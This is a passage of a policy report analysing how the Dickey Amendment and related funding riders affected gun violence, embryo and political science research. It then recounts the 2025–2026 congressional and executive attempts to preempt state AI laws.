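The next threat came from the executive branch. On 1 April 2025 the Trump administration began cutting 10,000 jobs at the health department, including many at the injury center. One employee told Mother Jones that all 40 people in her branch, which processed national data on injuries including gunshot wounds, had received layoff notices. NRA-ILA welcomed the cuts. The president's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed dissolving the center and moving its programs to a new agency, but the appropriations committees of both chambers refused. Experts told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that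 the administration might withhold the center's money even after Congress had provided it.

The layoffs did not depend on the Dickey Amendment or any other rider. An administration that wants to stop research can dismiss the people who do it, and the officials who remain will have the same reasons for caution as their predecessors in 1997. Appropriators kept the center's budget intact, but they have much less control over who is left to spend it.

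The clause is almost certainly still in force. Congress has to renew it every year and has done so under both parties, including in years when Congress funded the research. The current stopgap carries over the terms of the 2026 health spending law. For fiscal year 2027, the House committee approved its health bill on a party-line vote in June (Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill*, 2026), and the Senate committee released its version in November (KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations*, 2026). The American Public Health Association is asking its supporters to lobby Congress for gun research money in the final bill (APHA's *Urge Congress to support funding for gun violence prevention research*).

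## How much research was lost, and how much of that the rider caused

People who describe the damage done by the Dickey Amendment usually quote one of four numbers. The CDC's spending on gun injuries fell by 96 percent. Publications on gun violence fell by 64 percent. Federal funding for gun research was 1.6 percent of the amount expected from the death toll. When Congress began funding the research again, publications rose by 86 percent. Each number comes from real data, but they measure different things, and people often misquote the 64 percent figure.

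The rider and the loss of funding that came with it shrank a small federal program almost to nothing and probably reduced the number of original studies in health journals. But gun research got far less money than research on other major causes of death even before 1996, so the rider can't explain most of the gap critics point to.

### The money CDC stopped spending

The 96 percent figure comes from *Access Denied* (2013), by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that also campaigned against the Tiahrt Amendment. The report averages CDC's figures for "firearm injury prevention activities" over four-year periods, in 2012 dollars. CDC spent an average of $2.54 million a year from 1993 to 1996, $1.15 million from 1997 to 2000, $967,000 from 2001 to 2004, $561,000 from 2005 to 2008 and $103,000 from 2009 to 2012, which is 96 percent less than in the first period.

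If CDC had kept to its 1993–1996 average, it would have spent about $41 million on gun research over the next sixteen years. It spent about $11 million, so the loss was roughly $30 million. This is the firmest estimate in the dispute, because it comes from the agency's accounts and doesn't depend on how anyone searched for papers. But it assumes the program would have stayed the same size, and the injury center was only four years old in 1996, so its gun research might well have grown.

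Congress redirected the $2.6 million only once, in the 1997 budget, but CDC's spending on gun research fell by more than half and kept falling for another decade, presumably because managers did not replace old grants as they ended. According to *Access Denied*, CDC's main call for research proposals mentioned firearms until 2001 and then stopped. Sue Binder, who ran the injury center after Rosenberg, recalled that researchers generally sensed CDC was less likely to fund gun studies, so fewer applied.

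### A smaller share of a larger literature

The 64 percent figure comes from a 2016 letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Ted Alcorn of Everytown for Gun Safety, who counted articles on gun violence from 1960 to 2014. The share of scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64 percent between 1998 and 2012, as Alcorn explained in *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016). But the number of articles rose until 1999 and then stayed level through 2012, according to a summary of the letter by Gurrey, McCauley and colleagues in *Firearm-related research articles in health sciences by funding status and type* (2021).

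Alcorn's employer, Everytown for Gun Safety, blurred the distinction in *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), writing that "articles about gun violence decreased 64 percent". HuffPost first reported that spending had fallen by that much, then issued a correction that wrongly said publications had.

Gun research can fall by more than half as a share of all articles while the number of gun articles stays flat, because science as a whole keeps growing. John Lott, an economist who has long opposed gun control, made this point to House appropriators in March 2019. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) put the growth in all medical journal articles between 1996 and 2012 at 133 percent. If the number of gun articles had stayed the same, their share would have dropped to 1/2.33, or 43 percent, of its old level, a fall of 57 percent.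 Alcorn used a different database and slightly different years, but growth elsewhere in science probably accounts for most of the 64 percent fall he found.

The share is still worth measuring, because a healthy field usually grows along with the rest of science, and gun research had been growing much faster. In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) searched a large index of journal articles with 770 pairs of terms and screened the results by hand, which left about 1,800 papers from 1981 to 2018. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits a trend as a series of segments, to find the years when the field's growth changed.

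The share grew by about 18 percent a year from 1984 to 1996 and was roughly flat until 2002. It then fell by 8.4 percent a year until 2011, a total drop of slightly more than half, before rising by about 20 percent a year.

Chien and colleagues think the cumulative effect of the Dickey Amendment may explain the decline after 2002, since it takes several years to win a grant, do the research and publish it. That is plausible, but the same delay makes it hard to blame the rider for the end of rapid growth in 1996. Falling violence may have reduced interest in the subject. *Access Denied* counts 17,746 gun murders in 1991 and 10,801 in 2000. The rider also explains the recovery poorly, because the share began to rise at about the time Congress extended the clause to the whole health department.

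Comparing gun research with research on other subjects helps to separate the rider's effect from trends that affected all of medicine. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, by Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, compared articles on guns and young people with articles on other leading causes of death, before and after 1996. According to the 2017 *JAMA* letter that produced the 1.6 percent figure, the study found that gun articles increased, but by less than expected, which is evidence that the rider had a real effect.

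### Observed against expected

The authors of that letter were two medical informatics researchers, David Stark and Nigam Shah. Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, took 30 leading causes of death and found the death rate for each, along with federal research funding and the number of papers from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line through the 30 points:

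log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

The constants *a* and *b* describe how funding usually rises with deaths. Stark and Shah put the gun death rate into the equation and got an expected $1.4 billion in funding for gun research over the whole period. They found $22 million, or 1.6 percent of that. A second line, for publications, predicted 38,897 papers, and they found 1,738, or 4.5 percent.

A simpler version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice of predictor. *Access Denied* lists federal research money for cancer, heart disease, car crashes, stroke and diabetes, which adds up to $13.9 billion a year. Those five causes killed about 1.4 million Americans in 2009, so the government spent about $9,900 per death. Guns killed about 31,300 people that year. At the same rate, gun research would have received about $310 million. It received less than $2 million,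 or about 0.6 percent of that amount.

Now replace deaths with years of life lost, which *Access Denied* also lists. The five causes cost 4.53 million years, so the government spent about $3,070 per year of life. Guns cost 744,196 years, which brings the expected funding to $2.28 billion. The expected amount is seven times as large because gun deaths strike younger people. A gun death cost about 24 years on this measure and a heart disease death only about two. (The figures evidently ignore years lost after about retirement age.)

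| Comparison | Predictor | Expected gun research funding | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five causes | Deaths | $310 million | 0.6% |
| All five causes | Years of life lost | $2.28 billion | 0.09% |
| Car crashes only | Deaths | $470 million | 0.4% |
| Car crashes only | Years of life lost | $480 million | 0.4% |

If car crashes are the only comparison, the choice of predictor barely matters, because crashes and guns kill similar numbers of people at similar ages. But the $543 million figure for cars is generous. More than half of it was a request for a new highway data program, not money Congress had provided, and much of the rest covered the highway safety agency's general operations. Without the request, the expected amount falls to about $220 million.

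Stark and Shah's line implies an even lower figure, about $117 million a year. The Trace (2024) compared their estimate with the combined $25 million that CDC and NIH now receive for gun research, which is less than a quarter as much. Every version of the calculation finds a very large shortfall, but its size varies by a factor of about twenty.

The Trace (2017) reported that critics also objected to Stark and Shah's comparison of guns and sepsis. Stark and Shah's letter stated that the two killed about as many people, but that gun research got 0.7 percent as much money. Death certificates name one underlying cause, and sepsis often follows another illness, so it contributes to many more deaths than this method counts. The objection is fair, but sepsis is one of 30 points, and removing it would hardly move the line.

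Lott argued that a dollar may save more lives in one field than in another, and that laboratory research on disease costs more than statistical research on crime. The letter also leaves out private money and most work by economists and criminologists. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* grouped deaths by underlying behavior, such as smoking or poor diet, and found a correlation of only 0.16 between deaths and federal funding, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that, under those categories, deaths are a poor basis for calculating an "expected" amount of funding.

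Even a well-measured shortfall would not show that the rider caused it. Deaths from falls received less money relative to their toll than gun deaths did, and no rider restricted research on falls. Stark and Shah noted that injury research in general gets too little support. Before the rider, CDC spent $2.5 million a year, only about 2 percent of $117 million. If CDC had kept spending at that rate from 2004 to 2015, the 1.6 percent would have risen to about 3.5 percent. The rest of the gap either predates the rider or consists of growth that might have happened without it, and nobody can measure that growth.

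### Research on other money

Lott told the appropriators that only federal funding had declined and that gun research itself "never actually declined". He was right that Congress had not banned the research and that newspapers were wrong to report a "virtual ban". His count of medical journal articles was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, then jumped to 121 in 2013 and 196 in 2014. The federal grants that followed Sandy Hook came too late to have paid for that work. He calculated that the government had funded only 3.2 percent of the papers published from 1992 to 2013.

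Gurrey and colleagues tested much of this by searching health journals from 2000 to 2019 and reading the papers. They kept only original studies of gun injury or violence, leaving out commentaries, case reports and CDC's own surveillance reports. They found 55 studies from 2002–2003, 52 from 2004–2005, 35 from 2006–2007 and 25 from 2008–2009, so original research in health journals fell by more than half. If it had held steady at about 50 studies every two years, researchers would have published about 50 more between 2006 and 2011.

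Lott's own figures show a similar decline. He also counted 459 pages in 1996, 753 in 2002 and 456 in 2012. He compared 1996 with 2012 and reported virtually no net decrease, but the total fell by 39 percent from 2002 to 2012. Chien and colleagues found that the share of papers began to fall in 2002.

The two counts of federal funding are even further apart. Gurrey and colleagues found a federal grant behind 88 of 304 studies from 2000 to 2013, or 29 percent, while Lott's figure for papers from 2000 on was 3.3 percent. Part of the difference is that Lott counted medical journal articles of all kinds, many of which need no grant. He also assumed that a paper without a funding note had no outside funding, because journals require authors to mention it. That assumption is risky, since Gurrey and colleagues found no statement either way in 30 percent of their studies.

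Search terms can change the results just as much. *Actual Causes of Death* found no federal grants for firearms research between 2010 and 2014, while Lott, using a federal grants database, found 26 projects worth $7.6 million between 2011 and 2014. The Trace (2022) reported that researchers worded proposals and manuscripts cautiously, since a controversial one might "risk the research funding for an entire unit at a university". A search for "firearm" will miss a study whose authors avoided the word.

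Lott was right that other money eventually filled much of the gap. The number of studies with a federal grant fell from 22 in 2000–2001 to 7 in 2012–2013, but the total recovered to 52 because the number without one rose from 14 to 45 in four years. Foundations paid for many of these. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago spent more than $53 million over 15 years on gun violence research and advocacy, according to PolitiFact. That is more per year than CDC had spent before the rider. David Hemenway, a Harvard researcher, thought this showed how little CDC had been doing.

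But foundation money did not fund the same kind of research. The Trace reported that small grants and academic salaries could not support large data collection, experiments or clinical trials. The pattern of later federal funding supports this. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that health agencies had supported 27 experimental studies and the Justice Department's research agency none. From 2020 to 2022, CDC spent about $1.25 million for each paper it supported, and the Justice Department's agency spent about $280,000. These ratios are rough because a grant and its papers rarely fall in the same years.

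Some losses do not appear in any count of papers. CDC last asked about guns in 2004, in its large telephone survey, which gave figures for each state. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* points out that nobody has regularly collected state-level data on gun ownership since. Anyone studying whether a state law changed gun ownership must rely on indirect measures, whoever pays for the study.

### What happened when the money returned

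If the lack of federal money had held back research, the return of the money should have revived it. Megan Ranney, dean of the Yale School of Public Health, and her colleagues tested this in *JAMA Surgery* in 2024, using data on federal grants, registered clinical trials and publications on gun injury from 1985 to 2022. Poitras (2024), in *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research*, reports that CDC awarded about $49 million and NIH about $100.5 million from 2020 to 2022, and that trials rose by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent compared with 2017 to 2019.

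Funding had risen about fivefold, from $30 million, according to the Yale Daily News article *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*. But Chien and colleagues found that output was already growing by 20 percent a year from 2011 to 2018, and at that rate it would have grown by about 75 percent in three years anyway. Gurrey and colleagues counted 156 studies in 2016–2017 and 263 in 2018–2019, a 69 percent rise before Congress had provided any dedicated money. The sharp rise in gun deaths in 2020 would also have drawn researchers to the subject.

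The new money therefore explains less of the 86 percent than the headlines suggest. The increase in clinical trials is better evidence of the money's effect, because researchers register a trial when they start it and usually can't run one without a large grant. Ranney also noted that many researchers had published without federal support. Across the period, 47 percent of the papers reported no funding. Ranney took this as a sign that federal money encourages even researchers who don't receive it, but it could equally mean that much gun research doesn't need federal money.

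### The clause or the money

CDC's gun research revived only when Congress funded it, which suggests that the money mattered more than the clause. The records of two other agencies provide a further test.

NIH spent more on gun research after Congress extended the clause to the agency for fiscal year 2012. Lott's figures from the federal grants database show funding of $1.9 million a year from 2011 to 2014 and $10.8 million a year from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of it from NIH. Lott used these figures to argue that gun research was not short of money, but they are better evidence that the clause did not stop NIH from funding it.

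The Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, cut its gun research even though the clause never applied to it. It funded 32 gun studies between 1993 and 1999. According to *Access Denied*, guns' share of its social science budget fell from 3 percent in 1995 to zero about twelve years later, even though its total budget had grown fivefold by 2010. It funded no new gun studies from 2007 until after the Sandy Hook shooting. Lois Mock, who ran its gun research until 2008, said there was some research "we couldn't do because of political reasons". According to Everytown for Gun Safety, only 43 of the agency's 6,278 research projects between 2004 and 2017 concerned guns.

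One agency expanded its gun research while the clause applied to it, and the Justice Department gave up its gun research without being covered, so the clause's wording can't have been the main cause of either change. Political pressure may have discouraged the Justice Department even without a rider, in which case the 1996 fight did more damage than CDC's budget shows. But some of the decline in the department's research probably had nothing to do with the rider, since gun murders had fallen and the government had other priorities.

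Since 2025, agencies have stopped gun research even though they had money and permission to do it. RAND reports that, beginning around March 2025, NIH, CDC and the National Institute of Justice canceled grants they had already awarded, and withdrew planned calls for proposals or postponed reviews. By January 2026 none of them had issued a new call for research on gun violence, although Congress had provided money specifically for that research.

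### The embryo research ban

Jay Dickey also sponsored a ban on federal funding for embryo research, together with Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Congress first passed the ban, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, in January 1996, eight months before the gun clause, and has renewed it every year since. Unlike the gun clause, it restricts the research itself, by barring the health department from paying to create human embryos for research, or for research "in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed".

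In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, working with private money, reported that he had grown stem cells from human embryos. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists hoped to use them to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, but the cells then keep multiplying in the laboratory. Two months later Harriet Rabb, the health department's top lawyer, advised that the ban covered the extraction but not later research on the cells, because a stem cell is not an embryo.

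Later administrations kept that narrow reading. In 2001 President Bush allowed NIH to fund research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. This limit came from the White House, not the rider, and President Obama removed it in 2009. By 2010 NIH was spending more than $100 million a year on human embryonic stem cells.

James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked with adult stem cells, sued because they would have to compete with embryonic stem cell research for grants. In August 2010 a federal judge ordered NIH to stop funding that research, reading "research" to include the whole process from the destruction of the embryo onward. The appeals court in Washington suspended the order within weeks and overturned it by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011). The majority found the word "research" ambiguous and noted that Congress had written "are destroyed", in the present tense,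 which NIH could reasonably read as excluding work on cells extracted earlier. Congress had also kept renewing the ban while knowing how NIH read it. The same court ruled for the government again in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The ban still kept the government from paying scientists to make new cell lines or to study embryos directly, for instance to improve fertility treatment. Private donors and states paid for some of this work, and California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. But the main line of research got federal money within a few years of the discovery, while CDC mostly gave up its work on guns, even though its clause did not restrict research at all.

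### The political science ban

In March 2013 Congress added an amendment by Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, to the spending law for the rest of the fiscal year. It restricted the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for most federally funded basic research outside medicine. The NSF could no longer fund its political science program, except for projects that its director certified as promoting "national security or the economic interests of the United States". The program was then worth about $10 million a year.

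The foundation could still lawfully fund projects that its director certified. It asked reviewers to judge the proposals it already had against Coburn's test, but it canceled the next round of grants, due that August. Political scientists lost a chance to apply, and many could not tell whether a study of Congress or of voting would pass the test. A stopgap spending law extended the restriction into the autumn. Congress then left it out of the spending law for 2014, which President Obama signed in January, and the program returned to its usual rules.

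The restriction lasted about ten months, too short for its effect to show clearly in any publication count. The foundation kept its program staff, and political scientists could wait for the next round. The episode still shows that an exception may not keep research going if an official has to sign for every project and defend each signature to the senator who wrote the restriction.

### What makes a ban chill research

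Three bans are too few to isolate one cause, and several causes affected CDC at once. The evidence does suggest that threats to funding do the most harm, as they did at CDC. NIH lost no funding when Dickey-Wicker passed, and Congress roughly doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003. Patients' groups also lobbied for stem cell research, while few members of Congress would defend the budget of CDC's gun program.

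Vague wording mattered mainly because it left the decision to officials. A federal judge and an appeals court disagreed about what Dickey-Wicker meant, and NIH used the ambiguity to fund more research. CDC used the ambiguity in its own clause as a reason to do less. The political science clause was clear about which program it restricted but vague about which projects could continue, and NSF chose to wait. A precise ban makes it harder for hostile or nervous officials to stop lawful work, but also harder for willing officials to continue research.

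The effect of a rider therefore depends heavily on officials' willingness to support the research, and that willingness depends on legal and political backing as well as courage. Rabb gave NIH staff a written legal opinion they could rely on, and the administration at the time wanted the research. CDC's managers had no comparable support until President Obama's memorandum in 2013, and by then they had avoided the subject for sixteen years.

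How long a ban lasts affects how quickly a field recovers. The political science program lost one round of grants. Gun research lost federal support for much longer, and Alcorn found only about a dozen active authors in any given year, even after publications had begun to rise. The embryo ban has lasted longer than either, but NIH interpreted it in a way that let stem cell research continue, so scientists kept entering the field.

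An agency that read a new ban narrowly would now face a greater risk than NIH did that a court would reject its reading. In *Sherley*, the appeals court accepted NIH's interpretation because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means.

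## Attempts to block state AI laws through must-pass bills, 2025–2026

The riders on fuel economy, gun research and farm emissions restrained federal agencies. Since 2025, the main attempts to set AI policy through must-pass bills have targeted the states, which have written most US AI rules. Congress dropped two such attempts in 2025, and President Trump then pursued part of the same goal by executive order.

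Most of the earlier cases used funding bans, which bind federal agencies, whereas a preemption clause binds the states. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, so once Congress has preempted a state law, a company sued under it can have the case dismissed. The clause works without any federal funding and lasts as long as its text provides. A grant condition instead offers states money to comply, and a state that refuses the money keeps its law.

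The 2025 moratorium would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for a set period. Its sponsors first drafted it as direct preemption of those laws, then changed it to a condition on federal grants to satisfy a Senate rule. The final wording might have both preempted state laws and set a condition on grants.

### The House version

In May 2025 House Republicans were assembling a budget bill that would extend expiring tax cuts and raise the federal debt limit, so their party could hardly let it fail. The Energy and Commerce Committee released its part on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press. One section would give the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI. A subsection would bar states and local governments from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

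The final House text covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). "Automated decision systems" was the broadest term, covering any process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". Ordinary credit scoring fits that definition. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), Goodwin expected the text to affect oversight of finance, insurance, education and health care.

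The text exempted general laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main defenders, said states could therefore still use ordinary consumer protection law against fraud. Shortly before the floor vote, Republicans also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. They did so after talking to consumer protection groups, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

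Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, reviewed state laws to see what the moratorium would stop. In her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, she pointed out that states could still pass AI laws but not enforce them, which would give them little reason to pass any. A prosecutor could still charge someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim might lose the right to sue. Residents of seventeen states would lose their right under state privacy law to opt out of automated profiling. Maryland could not enforce its rules on the AI that its own agencies buy. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and read it broadly, but she noted where its effect was uncertain, as with Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices from imitation.

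DLA Piper noted that the text was also unclear about whether states could punish breaches from the moratorium years once the ten years ended. The marijuana rider left defendants facing a similar risk.

Democrats tried to remove the moratorium in the Energy and Commerce Committee and again in the Rules Committee, but failed both times. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending drew far more attention than AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote in June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

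### Why the Byrd rule changed the mechanism

Republicans used a budget reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A reconciliation bill must comply with the Byrd rule, which bars provisions unrelated to the budget. Any senator may object that a provision is "extraneous". The presiding officer then decides whether to uphold the objection, on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

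A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its effect on policy. Changing the terms on which the government spends money can count as a budget change, and the moratorium's sponsors relied on that. Obernolte told the committee that the section was meant to modernize federal computer systems and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so.

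The argument was weak because the $500 million would go to a federal department and none to the states. The department could replace its software whether or not Colorado enforced a law on algorithmic discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* reported that Democrats were preparing to challenge the provision in the Senate.

Senate Republicans released their own version on 5 June. It kept the moratorium at ten years but made it a condition of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend high-speed internet. The states would now receive the money, so the moratorium was much easier to describe as a term of spending. But the change also weakened the moratorium, at least on paper, because California could turn down the grant and keep enforcing its laws.

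The change also affected the constitutional argument. Critics of the House version said it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order states to refrain from passing laws, and that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties. Supporters could reply that the House clause met this test because it in effect gave AI companies a right to operate free of state rules. A grant condition mostly avoids the problem because a state agrees to it by accepting the money, although the Court does not allow Congress to coerce a state into agreeing.

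### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The Senate bill added $500 million to BEAD, which already had $42.45 billion from a 2021 law. Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee and led the redraft, maintained that the condition applied only to the new money. But in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely read the text as applying to all $42.45 billion.

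If the government divided the money equally among the 50 states, a state that kept its AI laws would risk $10 million on Cruz's reading and about $850 million on the other reading. Many states might give up $10 million to keep a law on deepfakes or hiring software, but few would give up $850 million, especially if they had already planned networks around the money.

The larger figure would also have raised a coercion question. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away states' existing Medicaid funds if they refused to expand the program. BEAD is far smaller than Medicaid, so a court might well have allowed the condition. But a threat to withhold money that Congress had promised four years earlier, on other terms, would have been harder to defend than a condition on new money.

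Arnold and Bullock found a second problem in the wording. The text provided that no state covered by the condition "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and it did not make the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. An AI company could therefore have asked a federal court to declare a state's law unenforceable, or used the moratorium as a defense when the state sued it, so the condition would have worked like preemption for any state that took the money.

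That was a reason to object under the Byrd rule. A grant could plausibly require a state to promise not to enforce AI laws, but not to let outside companies sue it. Arnold and Bullock wrote that the sponsors could fix both problems by limiting the penalty to the new BEAD money. That would have satisfied the rule, but the moratorium would then have had little force against a state willing to lose a small grant.

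### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senate Republicans were divided over the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected in May that her state needed its protections for artists and that "we can't call for a moratorium on these things" until Congress had passed a federal law. Josh Hawley of Missouri also criticized the moratorium. Republicans had 53 seats, so they could lose only three votes.

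On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. The deal kept the broadband condition but exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Judges would have had to decide law by law how much burden was too much. A state could not have known in advance whether its child safety law was exempt, and a company sued under that law would have had a strong reason to argue that it wasn't.

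Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July, as McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* records.

The vote makes the opposition look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, because once Blackburn withdrew her support, it was going to fail and its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. The Byrd rule left the moratorium in the bill but had forced its sponsors to replace a plain ban with a complicated condition on rural internet funding, which gave senators from states with many unconnected homes another reason to dislike it.

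### Conflicting rules, China and the missing federal law

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that 50 states will write 50 sets of rules. Obernolte and Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, said large companies could afford the lawyers to deal with them but small ones could not. Brett Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chair, said AI depends on infrastructure that crosses state lines, such as data centers that draw power from a neighboring state. Trump has argued that differing state rules would put the country at risk in its race with China.

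The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). Most of that would have to come from cheaper government purchases and the extra tax revenue of a productivity boom. The figure therefore depends on how much state laws would slow AI, which nobody had measured.

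State laws conflict in some areas, such as privacy, but less over the most advanced models. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of these models to plan against catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. In 2026 Illinois lawmakers built on these requirements and added independent audits. A company that met the Illinois standard would probably meet much of what the other two states require.

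Opponents mainly objected that no federal rule would replace the state laws. When Congress preempts state laws, it usually sets a standard of its own. The 1975 fuel economy law, for example, bars states from adopting their own fuel economy standards but requires the federal government to set one. DLA Piper called preemption without any federal law on the subject uncommon. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the five-year version would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

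Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member countries regulate AI separately. He was largely right, but the European Union had already passed an AI law for all of them. Heather wanted a pause on state AI laws so that Congress could take its time.

Obernolte answered that state legislators' attachment to their own privacy laws had helped to stop Congress from passing a national one, and that the same would happen with AI if states filled the gap. He hoped the moratorium would not need to last the full ten years. The disagreement depended largely on whether Congress would act once states were out of the way. In the seventeen months since the budget bill became law, Congress has not passed a national framework for AI. The House moratorium would have left the new California and New York laws unenforceable throughout, with nothing in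 their place. Companies with no state rules to worry about would have had less reason to want a federal one, though supporters can reply that the pressure to legislate would have been greater.

Preemption can also make a later funding ban much more damaging. When Congress froze fuel economy standards in the 1990s, states could not set their own, so no regulator could raise them. If Congress displaced state AI laws, gave the job of regulating AI to a federal agency and then added a rider blocking that agency's work, the country could end up with no working AI rules.

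### The defense bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new preemption language and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted it in the annual defense authorization bill. The Byrd rule applies only to reconciliation bills, so Republicans could return to preempting state laws directly in the defense bill. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need Democratic support.

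MacKenzie reported in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had put preemption in the version of the NDAA it passed, and that nobody had published the text Scalise was proposing. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that opposed adding preemption, but the complaint was sound, because members can only accept or reject the final version as a whole.

Democrats opposed using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress had to let states protect their residents. It also reported that Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to lead because Congress could not. The California Attorney General's Office asked Congress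 to keep the clause out of the bill and to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

Scalise gave up on adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill on 2 December, conceding that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. MeriTalk reported that the compromise text released that Sunday left it out. LawAI, a legal think tank, counted nearly two dozen other AI provisions in the bill, including one that created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced AI. A must-pass bill can evidently carry AI policy, including safety policy, when both parties accept it.

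### The December 2025 order

The White House had drafted an executive order on state AI laws in November and revived the idea as soon as the attempt to block those laws through the defense bill failed, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

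An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one worked through federal agencies. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the program's money for purposes other than building networks. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prohibit fraud or protect consumers and children.

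The funding threat recreated much of the broadband condition that the Senate had removed five months earlier. Other grants could come with a similar condition. Under the approach IAPP described in November, a state could stay eligible by having no AI laws or by signing a "binding agreement" not to enforce them in any year it wanted the money. The president has much less authority than Congress to set such terms, because agencies may attach only the conditions that Congress has allowed. A state that lost its grant could sue on that ground.

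The litigation task force has no federal AI law to enforce, so it has to argue that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an older federal statute. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued that the president has no power to eliminate state laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes three main results that agencies had produced by December 2026. On 20 March the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By asking, the administration conceded that it needed a statute.

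The Justice Department also joined the court fight over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but they don't fully explain it, because Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had been warning about a patchwork of state laws since at least spring 2025.

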